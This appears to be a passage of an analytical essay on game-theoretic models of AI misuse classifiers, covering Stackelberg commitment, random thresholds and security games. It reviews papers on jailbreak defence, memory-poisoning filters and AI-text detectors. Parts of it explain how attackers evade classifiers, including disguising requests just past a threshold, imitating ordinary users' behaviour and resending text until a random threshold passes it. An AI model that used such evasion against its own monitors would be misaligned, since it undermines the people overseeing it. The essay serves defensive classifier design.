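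The other approach is to look for a Nash equilibrium. According to Brückner and Scheffer, a defender can rely on it only if the attacker is rational and also plays the equilibrium, there is only one equilibrium, and the attacker knows nothing about the filter beforehand. The last condition fails if the attacker can send test messages and see which ones arrive.

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects alter their features, at a cost, to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition, calling the leader the Jury and the follower the Contestant. The Jury knows the cost of every possible change, the distribution of the people it will classify, and the correct answer for each of them. It publishes a classifier, and the Contestant then changes a person's features wherever a better result is worth the cost. The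 Jury wants its classifier to be right about as many people as possible after these changes, and the highest accuracy it can achieve is called the strategic maximum.

An indifferent Contestant makes no change. In the running example, the attacker therefore doesn't use a disguise at *u* = 0.6 and the classifier blocks any attack, so the defender again loses 0.36.

Hardt and colleagues also study a Jury that has only labelled examples, not the correct answer for everyone. They show that, for a natural class of cost functions, this Jury can still get arbitrarily close to the strategic maximum. The Contestant knows the published classifier in both versions, so this version relaxes only the assumption about what the Jury knows.

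Their result also partly supports using thresholds. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) summarises it as showing that if costs are separable, the best classifier is always a threshold classifier. Roughly, a cost is separable if it compares a number that depends on where somebody ends up with a number that depends on where they started. The cost of disguise in the running example is separable because it is the difference between the starting score and the final one.

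In strategic classification, everyone can change their features, including people who deserve a good result, whereas the harmless users in the running example never respond, and *u*² covers all the trouble the classifier causes them. Real users do rephrase blocked requests. Some false positives would then turn into extra effort for honest users, which a developer who counts only blocks would miss. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* cites several studies that found that improving a classifier's performance against gaming can increase the burden on the people it classifies.

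For most realistic classifiers, nobody can compute the best rule exactly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which still uses the definitions of Hardt and colleagues, describes finding the global optimum in strategic classification as computationally intractable. Developers who follow the model can at best approximate its solution.

Both of these early models cover a single round. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a learner who publishes a new classifier in each round and learns from the results. It measures performance by Stackelberg regret, the learner's average loss minus the average loss that the best fixed classifier would have had, given the responses to that classifier. Suppose the defender in the running example uses *u* = 0.1 in every round. The attacker disguises by 0.1 each time, and the defender loses 1.01 per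 round. If the attacks were held fixed, a slightly larger *u* would have blocked them all with a loss of about 0.01, giving a regret of about 1 per round. Stackelberg regret instead accounts for the attacker answering the larger *u* with a slightly larger disguise. The best fixed classifier then loses 0.36, so the Stackelberg regret is 0.65 per round.

### Security games

The best-known practical uses of the leader-follower model are in physical security. *Stackelberg Security Games*, a 2018 survey by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, describes a defender with too few guards to protect all of its targets. The defender commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and then chooses a target.

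The survey gives an example with four targets and two guards, and a solution in which the attacker does equally well at every target. The table below adds each side's average payoff under that solution.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if covered / uncovered | Defender's payoff if covered / uncovered | Chance of cover | Attacker's average | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 / 1 | 0 / −1 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.50 |
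| 2 | −4 / 2 | −1 / −2 | 1/3 | 0 | −1.67 |
| 3 | −4 / 4 | 0 / −3 | 1/2 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −5 / 10 | −2 / −10 | 2/3 | 0 | −4.67 |

The attacker has no reason to prefer one target to another, but the defender loses 0.5 on average from an attack on target 1 and more than nine times as much from an attack on target 4. Sinha and colleagues use the most common solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that the attacker picks target 1.

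They argue that the defender can usually bring this about with a small adjustment. In this example, lowering the cover on target 1 from 50% to 49% gives the attacker an average payoff of 0.02 there and no more than 0 anywhere else. The attacker then strictly prefers target 1, and the defender's average loss rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. The change from 0.6 to 0.61 in the running example works the same way. But both adjustments require the defender to know the attacker's payoffs exactly. If target 4 were worth slightly more to the attacker than the defender believed, the attacker would choose it instead.

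The Los Angeles airport has used a security game since 2007 to randomise checkpoints on its entrance roads, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used one since 2009 to schedule its marshals. The US Coast Guard uses another to plan patrols at several ports. These deployments show that organisations can compute and follow such strategies, but they are weaker evidence that attackers observe the probabilities and respond as the model predicts.

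Vorobeychik (2016), in *Adversarial AI*, argues that the main idea in security games is the order of moves, and that the targets are secondary. On this view, the same model covers any case in which a defender moves first and an attacker responds optimally, including attacks on machine-learning systems. It would therefore apply to a classifier, even though a classifier has no guards to share out among targets. This seems right for the mathematics, but the practical results are harder to transfer because they come from places with a short, known list of targets, such as the eight terminals at the Los Angeles airport. Security games also normally let the defender randomise, and a developer could randomise a classifier's threshold in the same way.

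### Recent uses in AI

Four recent papers apply parts of the model to AI systems. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) suggests using security games to allocate human and automated oversight. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a whole conversation between an attacker and a language model. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) studies a filter for the notes an AI agent stores between sessions, where an attacker may try to plant false entries. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) studies tools that try to detect AI-written text and how writers respond to them.

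| Paper | Leader | What the follower observes | What stays fixed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Auditor, evaluator or deployer | The oversight policy, including its probabilities | The payoffs for each target | None, a proposal |
| Han and Zhu | The model's defender, in each round | Each reply from the model | The payoffs and the number of rounds | A reported demonstration of a defence system |
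| Gowda | Designer of the memory filter | The threshold and the statistics behind it | The scoring method and the attacker's limit on entries | Tests, mostly on synthetic entries |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | An institution or the public, whose detector is given | The exact threshold | The threshold and the penalty | Proofs, and word counts from research abstracts |

Kim and colleagues describe three uses of the leader-follower model. An auditor could decide which pieces of human feedback to check before a developer trains a model on them. An evaluator with too few reviewers could divide them among areas such as coding and medicine. A company with several models could decide which one to trust with which task. In the auditing case, the auditor is the leader because it commits to an audit policy before the data arrive, even though the attacker corrupts the data before anyone checks it. The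 analysis assumes that the attacker sees the whole policy. Kim and colleagues admit that this would rarely happen, but defend the assumption as conservative.

In the evaluation and deployment cases, the attacker represents accidental failures as well as people. Accidental failures do not adapt to gaps in the review schedule. Planning as if they did protects against the worst case, but it may also move reviewers away from the areas where failures are most likely.

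They acknowledge that to use the model, a developer would have to estimate how much damage each kind of corrupted data or failure does, often from very little evidence about real attackers. The number of tasks is practically unlimited, and the payoffs may shift quickly as models and attackers change. None of the three proposals concerns the threshold of a misuse classifier, though Kim and colleagues point out that treating poisoned data as a static classification problem encourages attackers to aim just below the threshold.

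In Han and Zhu's game, the defender accepts, rejects or redirects each request, and the attacker sees the reply before sending the next one. The defender, as leader, therefore commits to one reply at a time, and the attacker learns about the defence only from those replies. The defender needs to look ahead because a reply that is safe in one round can help the attacker in the next. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and any other outcome is worth 0 to both.

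These payoffs don't penalize the defender for refusing a harmless user. A defender who refused every request would get 0, the best result available, so the game as written has a trivial solution that Han and Zhu obviously don't want. The running example would have the same problem without the *u*² term, because the defender could set *u* = 1, block nearly everything and lose nothing.

Han and Zhu use a local test because there are too many possible conversations to solve the full game. Roughly, a point in a conversation counts as stable if the classifier or model has blocked the attacker there and small variations on the request would rarely succeed on average. An adaptive attacker, however, looks for the best variation. If one variation in a hundred works, the average success rate is only 1%, but an attacker who finds that one succeeds every time. Han and Zhu report that a defence built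 on their framework neutralises adaptive attackers, but the stability condition alone would not guarantee this.

Gowda's paper is the closest of the four to the running example. The filter scores each new entry and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. The defender's loss is the attacker's success rate plus a weighted false positive rate, and the attacker knows the threshold exactly. Gowda states that an equilibrium exists when the defender can choose the threshold from a closed interval. This would show that a best threshold exists but wouldn't identify it.

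The proof has a gap because it relies on the defender's loss being upper semicontinuous. This property guarantees a maximum on a closed interval, but the defender needs a minimum, which may not exist. In the running example, there is no minimum if ties go against the defender, as they do in Gowda's definition. The loss is then 1.36 at *u* = 0.6 but falls towards 0.36, without reaching it, as *u* approaches 0.6 from above, so for every threshold there is a better one. The proof also leaves out the false positives in the definition. A best threshold may still exist in particular cases, and a defender can always choose one that is nearly best, so the gap matters more for the theorem than for practice.

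In the paper's experiments, Gowda tested several filters against three known attacks, using a memory of 1,000 mostly synthetic entries. A combination of filters stopped all three attacks without false positives, which Gowda describes as the defender's ideal equilibrium. But in an equilibrium the attacker plays a best response to the filters in place, and three attacks chosen in advance may not include that response.

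Jagadeesan and colleagues take the detector's threshold and penalty as given and study how people respond, so they leave out the leader's problem. Each writer decides how much of a text to have an AI model write and how much to edit the result so that it looks less like AI writing.

A detector can provably lead some writers to use AI more, however severe the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer's own text has arguments worth 10 and stylistic quirks that take away 1, while an AI version has arguments worth 11 and quirks that take away 3. Without a detector, the writer prefers their own text, by 9 to 8. A detector with a heavy penalty would flag both texts, so the writer removes the quirks from whichever one they use. If the effort of editing takes away 2.8 for their own text and 3.2 for the AI version, the edited texts are worth 7.2 (10 − 2.8) and 7.8 (11 − 3.2), and the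 writer switches to AI. The effect can't occur if editing is impossible, because writers can then avoid the detector only by using AI less.

Quality can also fall, for example when writers give up useful help from AI to avoid the penalty. In this model, a detector never raises the feature it measures. The running example has the same gap between the measured feature and the real aim. When *u* is between 0 and 0.6, attacks have lower scores than before, but they all succeed and do the same damage. A developer who judged the classifier by the average score of incoming requests would see an improvement.

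To compare the game-theoretic model with real behaviour, Jagadeesan and colleagues sampled 3,000 computer science abstracts per month from 2013 to 2025 and looked for words whose use rose and then fell within a three-year window. Among the words whose use changed most, far more stylistic words showed this pattern in 2022–2025 than in any earlier window. Writers may have adopted AI phrasing and then removed it to avoid suspicion, or newer AI models may use those words less. Jagadeesan and colleagues make no causal claim. People who edit an abstract also differ from people who want help with a cyberattack, so the study is better evidence about how the game-theoretic model works than about how attackers behave.

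### The assumptions behind the solution

The running example reaches a loss of 0.36 only under the following assumptions, most of which the other models share in some form.

1. The defender is committed to the rule. Once *u* = 0.6 has deterred the attack, a smaller *u* would reduce the cost of false positives, but the defender doesn't switch to it.
2. The rule is a single threshold, with no randomness.
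3. The attacker knows the threshold exactly before choosing a disguise. Jagadeesan and colleagues make the same assumption and list it among the limitations of their model.
4. The defender knows the attacker's payoffs. These include the value of success, the cost of each disguise and the value of staying away. There is also only one attacker, or all attackers have the same payoffs.
5. The attacker chooses a best response. Sinha and colleagues consider this unrealistic in some areas, such as wildlife protection, where researchers instead estimate how likely an attacker is to choose each target.
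6. An indifferent attacker does what suits the defender. This is the cheapest assumption to drop, since a slightly larger *u* removes the tie.
7. The threshold stays fixed while the attacker responds, and the game ends after one round.

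## What commitment adds, and why the threshold may be random

In a leader-follower game, the leader moves first, the follower observes the move, and the leader cannot take it back. A developer that deploys a classifier moves first, but attackers may not know the classifier's threshold, and the developer can change it at any time. Moving first gives the developer no advantage unless attackers can observe the threshold and the developer is bound to it.

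### Moving first, being observed and being bound

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the advantage of commitment with a small game. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top gives the leader 1 more than Bottom whatever the follower does. A follower who can't see the leader's choice therefore expects Top and plays Left, and both players get 1. Choosing first doesn't change this, because the follower can't respond to a choice they can't see.

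If the leader announces Bottom but can still change its mind, the follower expects it to switch to Top and plays Left again. A leader bound to Bottom without the follower's knowledge does even worse, getting 0 because the follower still plays Left. The follower plays Right, which gives the leader 2, only when the leader is bound to Bottom and the follower knows it.

The leader can do even better by committing to a coin toss between the rows. The follower then averages 0.5 from either column. The leader averages 2.5 if the follower picks Right, but only 0.5 if it picks Left. If the leader instead commits to playing Bottom 51% of the time, the follower strictly prefers Right, and the leader averages 2.49.

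Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that this advantage is general: a leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as its Nash equilibrium payoffs when the same game is played simultaneously. The result extends to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. For Nash equilibria, the result holds because the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have used in simultaneous play, and it does at least as well if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

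Partial commitment does not offer the same guarantee. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders who can commit only to a set of actions, much as a developer might promise to keep its threshold within a published band. If the available sets are non-overlapping intervals, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs under simultaneous play and full commitment. With other sets, the leader can get less than its worst payoff in simultaneous play.

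### The running example without commitment

In the running example, an attack passes if its disguise *d* is at least *u*. The attacker gets 0.6 for success, minus *d*. The defender loses *u*², plus 1 if an attack passes.

If neither side sees the other's choice, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender knew the attacker's disguise level and it was below 0.6, the defender would set *u* just above it, and the attacker would then disguise a little more. Once *u* went above 0.6, the attacker would give up. The defender would then have no reason to block anything and would return *u* to 0, which would bring the attacker back.

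In the simultaneous-move equilibrium, both sides randomise. The defender draws *u* uniformly from the range 0 to 0.6, so a disguise of *d* passes with probability *d*/0.6. The attacker's average payoff is

0.6 × (*d*/0.6) − *d* = 0

for every *d* in that range. Staying away also pays 0, so the attacker has no reason to prefer any of these options. It attacks with probability 0.36 and chooses *d* with density 2*d*, which makes large disguises more common than small ones. The probability of an attack with a disguise of at least *u* is then 0.36 − *u*², and the defender's expected loss at any *u* up to 0.6 is

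*u*² + (0.36 − *u*²) = 0.36.

The density 2*d* keeps the defender indifferent because raising *u* slightly increases the loss from false positives at a rate of 2*u* and stops additional attacks at the same rate. On average, false positives account for 0.12 of the loss and successful attacks for 0.24, so two-thirds of the attacks get through.

The total of 0.36 equals the defender's loss from committing to a fixed *u* of 0.6. The two match because the defender is indifferent among a set of values that includes 0.6, and 0.6 stops practically every attack. Committing to a single threshold therefore doesn't reduce the defender's loss here. It only trades successful attacks for false positives, and a developer might still welcome that trade if it suspected that it had underestimated the harm from an attack.

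### Why attackers imitate ordinary users

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, find the same need for randomness in a simultaneous-move game with many kinds of attack. A user is an attacker with probability *p* and an ordinary user otherwise. The attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour *v*, such as how often to access a particular server, and receives a reward *R*(*v*) for it. Ordinary users choose patterns from a distribution *P*<sub>N</sub> that both players know. The defender chooses a classifier, which is any rule that flags some patterns and passes the rest. The payoffs are

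*U*<sub>A</sub> = *R*(*v*) − *c*<sub>d</sub> if the classifier flags *v*, and *R*(*v*) if it does not,

*U*<sub>D</sub> = −*U*<sub>A</sub> − ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *c*<sub>fa</sub> × *F*.

Here *c*<sub>d</sub> is the cost of detection to the attacker, *c*<sub>fa</sub> is the cost of a false positive, and *F* is the share of ordinary users that the classifier flags. The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* is the number of ordinary users per attacker.

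A fixed classifier is rarely part of an equilibrium, because an attacker who knew the classifier would choose the most rewarding pattern it doesn't flag, and a defender who knew that choice would start flagging the pattern.

The defender could flag any combination of patterns, so ten patterns allow 1,024 different classifiers. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only threshold classifiers, which flag every pattern worth at least some amount *t* to an attacker. With ten patterns, there are at most eleven of these.

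The proof uses the fact that the classifier affects both players' payoffs only through the probability that it flags each pattern. In equilibrium, a more rewarding pattern is at least as likely to be flagged as a less rewarding one. Otherwise, no attacker would use the less rewarding pattern, and flagging it would only hurt ordinary users. The defender can produce any set of probabilities with this property by choosing among thresholds at random.

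The theorem's threshold differs from a misuse classifier's, which applies to how harmful a request looks. To follow the theorem, a developer would have to rank requests by how much answering them would help an attacker. A dull technical question that solves an attacker's main problem would then score higher than an alarming request whose answer is useless.

The following example applies their formulas to invented numbers. One user in five is an attacker, and *c*<sub>d</sub> and *c*<sub>fa</sub> are both 4.

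| Reward to an attacker | Share of ordinary users | Attacker's probability | Probability of a flag | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 8% | 32% | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 2% | 8% | 50% | 1 |

The defender flags nothing half the time, flags only the most rewarding pattern a quarter of the time, and flags the top two for the remaining quarter. These probabilities keep the attacker indifferent because each step up in reward gains 1 but raises the risk of losing 4 by 25 percentage points. In general, the probability of each threshold inside the defender's range is the increase in reward at that point divided by *c*<sub>d</sub>.

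The attacker uses the two most rewarding patterns exactly four times as often as ordinary users do. If it used either one more often, the defender would gain by always flagging that pattern. If it used either one less often, the harm from false positives would outweigh the benefit of flagging, and the defender would stop. The attacker therefore copies the proportions of normal behaviour, but only across these two patterns. It never uses the most common pattern, which is worth nothing to it. The rest of its probability goes to the least rewarding pattern it uses, where the proportion need not match.

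The attacker in this model keeps the reward even after detection. Dritsoula and colleagues say this assumption suits fake news or a malicious app, which does its damage before anyone removes it, but not a spam filter that stops a message before the recipient sees it. By the same reasoning, it doesn't suit a classifier that blocks an answer. It better fits offline monitoring that closes an account after the attacker has received some help. Their analysis also assumes that the attacker loses the same amount when detected, whatever the pattern, and that all attackers have the same payoffs.

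Few attackers will calculate a probability distribution. Dritsoula and colleagues note that a mixed strategy can also describe a population whose members behave differently, and that studies have found athletes randomise much as equilibrium theory predicts. But athletes practise a lot and see the result immediately, while attackers who lose an account after a few attempts have much less opportunity to learn.

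Commitment would add nothing to this game. Once the defender has chosen its probabilities, every gain to the attacker is an equal loss to the defender. All of the attacker's best responses therefore leave the defender equally well off, so it doesn't matter how the attacker breaks ties. The defender's equilibrium strategy also gives it the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker is a script that doesn't respond to the defence. The running example lacks this guarantee because the defender gets no benefit from the effort the attacker puts into a disguise.

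### Committing to a random threshold

Now suppose the defender in the running example commits to drawing *u* uniformly from 0 to 0.6. The attacker knows the distribution, but the defender keeps the drawn value secret because an attacker who saw it could match it. Every disguise up to 0.6 is still worth 0 to the attacker on average, the same as staying away. Models usually assume that an indifferent attacker picks the option the defender prefers, so the attacker stays away. The defender then loses 0.12, all of it from false positives.

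This is a third of the loss from the fixed threshold at *u* = 0.6, which blocks more than deterrence requires. To deter the attacker, the defender only has to keep the probability that a disguise of *d* passes at or below *d*/0.6. A disguise of 0.1, for example, has to be blocked only five times in six, but the fixed threshold blocks it every time. The uniform distribution meets the limit exactly for every *d*, so any other distribution that deters the attacker blocks more harmless requests. Letting the attacker make a small profit would increase the defender's total loss, because the successful attacks would add more loss than the reduction in false positives would remove.

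| Arrangement | Loss from false positives | Loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play, both sides randomise | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Commitment to *u* = 0.6, attacker stays away | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Commitment to uniform *u* on [0, 0.6], attacker stays away | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Same commitment, attacker disguises by 0.6 | 0.12 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Commitment to uniform *u* on [0, 0.61], attacker stays away | 0.124 | 0 | 0.124 |

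The defender uses the same distribution in simultaneous play as in the commitment where it loses 0.12, and the attacker's average payoff is 0 in both cases. The whole gain of 0.24 from commitment therefore comes from tie-breaking. The indifferent attacker attacks 36% of the time in simultaneous play, but the model assumes that it never attacks under commitment. If the attacker instead chose a disguise of 0.6, it would get through every time without lowering its own payoff. The defender would then lose 1.12, which is more than it would lose with no classifier.

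### How fragile random commitments are

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable* that random commitments normally have this weakness. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. Their theorem covers games where each player has finitely many actions. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn from any continuous probability distribution, then with probability one there is a single optimal commitment, and it is either a fixed action or random and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are also random, a fixed optimal commitment is stable with probability one.

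The proof is geometric. A random commitment is a list of probabilities, one for each of the leader's actions. The lists fall into regions according to the follower's best response. Within a region, the leader's average payoff is a linear function of the probabilities, so it is highest at a corner. A corner where the leader randomises lies on the border between two regions, so the follower is indifferent between two responses. The leader would get the same payoff from both only by a coincidence of probability zero.

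The coin toss between Top and Bottom is one of these corners, where the wrong response lowers the leader's payoff by 2. Another theorem in the paper shows that when the leader's payoffs come from a wide range, an optimal commitment is unlikely to be both random and have only a small gap between the good and bad responses. Bulinski and colleagues warn that this does not by itself make a large gap likely, because the optimal commitment may be a fixed action.

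According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), if the leader's optimal commitment in a game without accidental ties is a fixed action, that action forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's best response. The leader then has nothing to gain by breaking the commitment. This doesn't apply to the fixed *u* of 0.6 in the running example, because a random commitment beats it and the defender would want to lower *u* once the attacker had stayed away.

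The 2026 theorem covers finite games, so it doesn't strictly apply to the running example, in which both players choose from a continuous range. A finite version would be easy to write down, because a developer can set a threshold only to so many decimal places. But the theorem also requires generic payoffs, meaning payoffs without special relationships between them, and realistic models often have such relationships. In a zero-sum game, for example, every optimal commitment is stable, and the game of Dritsoula and colleagues is close enough to zero-sum that ties can't hurt the defender.

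In generic finite games, the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimal payoff even if the follower breaks every tie against it. The leader only has to move slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent, as it did by playing Bottom 51% of the time. This result is a good reply to the worry about ties, and it predates the theorem. Bulinski and colleagues accept it and credit it to von Stengel and Zamir. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) also shows that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single value in generic games.

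The defender in the running example can do the same by drawing *u* uniformly from 0 to 0.61. Every disguise then has a negative average payoff, so the attacker strictly prefers not to use one, and the defender loses about 0.124. The defender keeps almost all the gain from commitment without relying on the attacker to break ties in its favour. But the attacker has to know that the defender is committed to the wider range, because it might still attack if it believed the defender would use a narrower one.

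Bulinski and colleagues object that a follower who makes small mistakes can still do great damage when the commitment is this close to the point of indifference. An attacker who disguises by 0.61 gets through every time and ends up only 0.01 worse off than by staying away. If success is worth 0.62 to the attacker rather than 0.6, the same attack is better than staying away and so is not a mistake. They recommend methods that account for any response close to the follower's best one, but acknowledge that these do not scale to large games.

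In the running example, a wider margin adds fairly little to the defender's loss. If the defender draws *u* uniformly from 0 to *w*, it loses *w*²/3 when the attacker stays away. An attacker who disguises by *w* gives up *w* − 0.6.

| Upper end of the range, *w* | Defender's loss if the attacker stays away | What the attacker gives up by disguising by *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.120 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 0.124 | 0.01 |
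| 0.70 | 0.163 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.213 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.333 | 0.40 |

Even the widest range gives the defender a smaller loss than the fixed threshold at *u* = 0.6. It doesn't protect the defender completely, because an attacker still gives up little by trying a small disguise. With *w* = 0.7, an attacker willing to give up 0.01 can disguise by 0.07 and get through one time in ten. The defender's loss is then about 0.263, still well below 0.36. With *w* = 0.61, the same sacrifice would get the attacker through every time. Ties are therefore a minor problem, and the size of the margin matters much more.

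All of these figures are for an attacker who makes one attempt. If the developer drew a new threshold for every request, an attacker could resend the same text until the threshold was lenient enough to let it through.

### When the attacker may not have observed the strategy

A developer may not know whether attackers have worked out its detection strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games, the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy in simultaneous play. In those games, the developer can use the same strategy whether or not attackers have worked it out.

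Their theorem assumes that the attacker chooses one target, and that covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker if that target is attacked. The defender must also be free to leave out part of any schedule, so that a guard who could cover two targets may cover only one. Under these conditions, every optimal commitment for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. If there are several equilibria, the defender can't pick the wrong one, because any of the defender's equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's.

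The checkpoints at the Los Angeles airport satisfy the condition on schedules because each covers one target, but the US air marshals do not because they have to fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which a single guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The defender much prefers an attack on target 1 to one on target 2. If the defender commits to guarding the first pair half the time, the attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 2. If the attacker breaks this tie in the defender's favour, it attacks target 1, and the defender's average payoff is 9.5. In simultaneous play, the defender always guards the first pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

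The result also fails when an attacker can hit several targets at once. In another of their examples, the defender has one guard and the attacker can hit two of three targets. Target 1 is very sensitive, and guarding it only reduces the defender's loss from an attack there from 11 to 10. A defender who commits still covers target 1 two-thirds of the time, because that is enough to send the attacker to the other two. In simultaneous play, the attacker can't observe the coverage, so guarding target 1 can only reduce the damage, not deter an attack. The defender therefore leaves it open, and the attacker always hits it. The defender's average payoff is −5 with commitment and −12.5 without it.

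In their experiments, the best commitment was almost always a Nash strategy when the attacker chose one target, even in games that did not meet the condition on schedules. When the attacker chose several targets, the best commitment was not a Nash strategy in a relatively large number of games.

Misuse detection does not meet these conditions well. In a security game, the defender has a fixed number of guards and can place them anywhere without penalty, whereas lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more honest users whether or not anybody attacks. A classifier with one threshold for all cybersecurity requests also can't be made more lenient toward a single kind of attack. Many attackers pursue several goals at once, and some use thousands of accounts. The theorem better fits a fixed team of human reviewers who can check any flagged conversation, provided that each attacker has only one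 conversation worth catching.

The two kinds of game do recommend the same distribution in the running example, but for a different reason. Dividing the attacker's payoff by 0.6 and adding *u*² doesn't change its best responses, because it has no control over *u*. Subtracting *d*/0.6 from the defender's loss doesn't change the defender's best responses either, because it has no control over *d*. Both players' payoffs then depend on the same quantity,

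*s* + *u*² − *d*/0.6,

where *s* is 1 if an attack passes and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants this quantity to be as large as possible and the defender wants it to be as small as possible, so the adjusted game is zero-sum. The uniform distribution on [0, 0.6] holds its average to 0.12, and no other distribution can guarantee less. The defender's real loss is this quantity plus *d*/0.6, so no commitment can bring the real loss below 0.12, and the uniform distribution reaches that figure when the attacker stays away.

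A developer in this defender's position could use nearly the same random threshold whether or not attackers knew the distribution. But the argument works only if every successful attack does the same harm, and the requests a misuse classifier screens range from minor fraud to help with weapons.

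## Whether a developer can bind itself to a detection rule

In the running example, the defender loses only 0.12 with the random threshold, provided that attackers believe it will stay in place. Once they believe this and stay away, the classifier blocks only harmless requests. The defender could then avoid the whole 0.12 loss by switching the classifier off, or a loss of 0.36 if it had committed to the fixed threshold at *u* = 0.6. An attacker who expects the defender to do this attacks without disguise and gains 0.6, while the defender loses 1. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the planner benefits from announcing it but later does best by abandoning it.

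A developer that sees no attacks also can't easily tell whether its classifier is deterring people or nobody wanted to attack. If nobody did, switching the classifier off would be the right decision.

Real developers are in a slightly different position, because some people attack anyway. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Cases like this give the company a reason to keep running classifiers, but they don't help much in deciding how strict the classifiers should be.

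### The opposite temptation

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a designer who would later want to rely on its data more heavily than it promised. The designer might be a bank or a search engine. It wants to give each person a treatment *y* that matches a characteristic *η*, such as creditworthiness, but it sees only a score *x* that the person can inflate. People also differ in *γ*, their ability or willingness to game the score. The designer announces a linear rule,

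*Y*(*x*) = *βx* + *β*<sub>0</sub>,

and people respond with

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *m* measures how easy the score is to manipulate. The designer's loss is the average of (*Y*(*x*) − *η*)². A larger *β* makes the treatment depend more on the score, which gives people more reason to inflate it. Because they inflate it by different amounts, the score then reveals less about *η*.

A designer that ignored gaming would set *β* = 1. After people responded, it could estimate the relationship between *η* and the new scores, adopt the smaller coefficient it found, and repeat this after each new response. It might eventually reach a fixed point, where the rule is the best one for the scores people produce under it. This fixed point is also the game's Nash equilibrium.

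In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, *η* and *γ* are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, and *m* is 1. When people respond to *β*, the best coefficient for their scores is 1/(1 + *β*²), so the fixed point is about 0.68. With the best choice of *β*<sub>0</sub>, the designer's loss is (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴, which is lowest when *β* is about 0.59. The table splits the loss into the part that remains even with the best linear use of the scores and the part that comes from using them differently.

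| Rule | *β* | Loss from uninformative scores | Loss from not using them optimally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Best commitment | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Switch to 0.74, before people react | 0.74 | 0.258 | 0 | 0.258 |
| Switch to 0.74, after people react | 0.74 | 0.355 | 0.015 | 0.370 |

At the fixed point, the designer already makes the best use of the scores, so lowering *β* slightly uses them almost as well. It also reduces gaming, which makes the scores noticeably more informative. Once people have adjusted to a *β* of 0.59, their scores are reliable enough that the designer would prefer 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would help only until people noticed, and would then leave the designer worse off than at the fixed point.

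The temptations differ because the two commitments have different purposes. The defender in the running example keeps a rule stricter than the remaining traffic justifies to keep attackers away. Frankel and Kartik's designer can't keep anyone away, so it promises to respond less to the score, and people manipulate their scores less in return. Their *β* measures how much the treatment changes with the score, not how strict the rule is, whereas a threshold switches the treatment at a single point.

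The nearest equivalent in a misuse classifier is the difference between what a user gets when a request passes and when it doesn't. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, which makes that difference smaller. Suppose the older model's answer were worth 0.1 to the attacker in the running example. Getting past the classifier would then add only 0.5, so a *u* of 0.5 would be enough to discourage disguise, and the loss from false positives would fall from 0.36 to 0.25. But the defender would also have to count any harm done by the older model's answer.

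Frankel and Kartik's result depends on the designer caring about *η* and not much about *γ*, and it can reverse if the designer puts too much weight on *γ*. A developer may well care about *γ*, since somebody who works hard to disguise a request probably has a reason. But the people with the most harmful requests may also be the keenest to game the score. If so, the committed rule is still less sensitive than any fixed point with a positive *β*, and commitment can help a great deal. In an extreme case, the fixed point does hardly better than ignoring the score, while the best commitment is nearly perfect.

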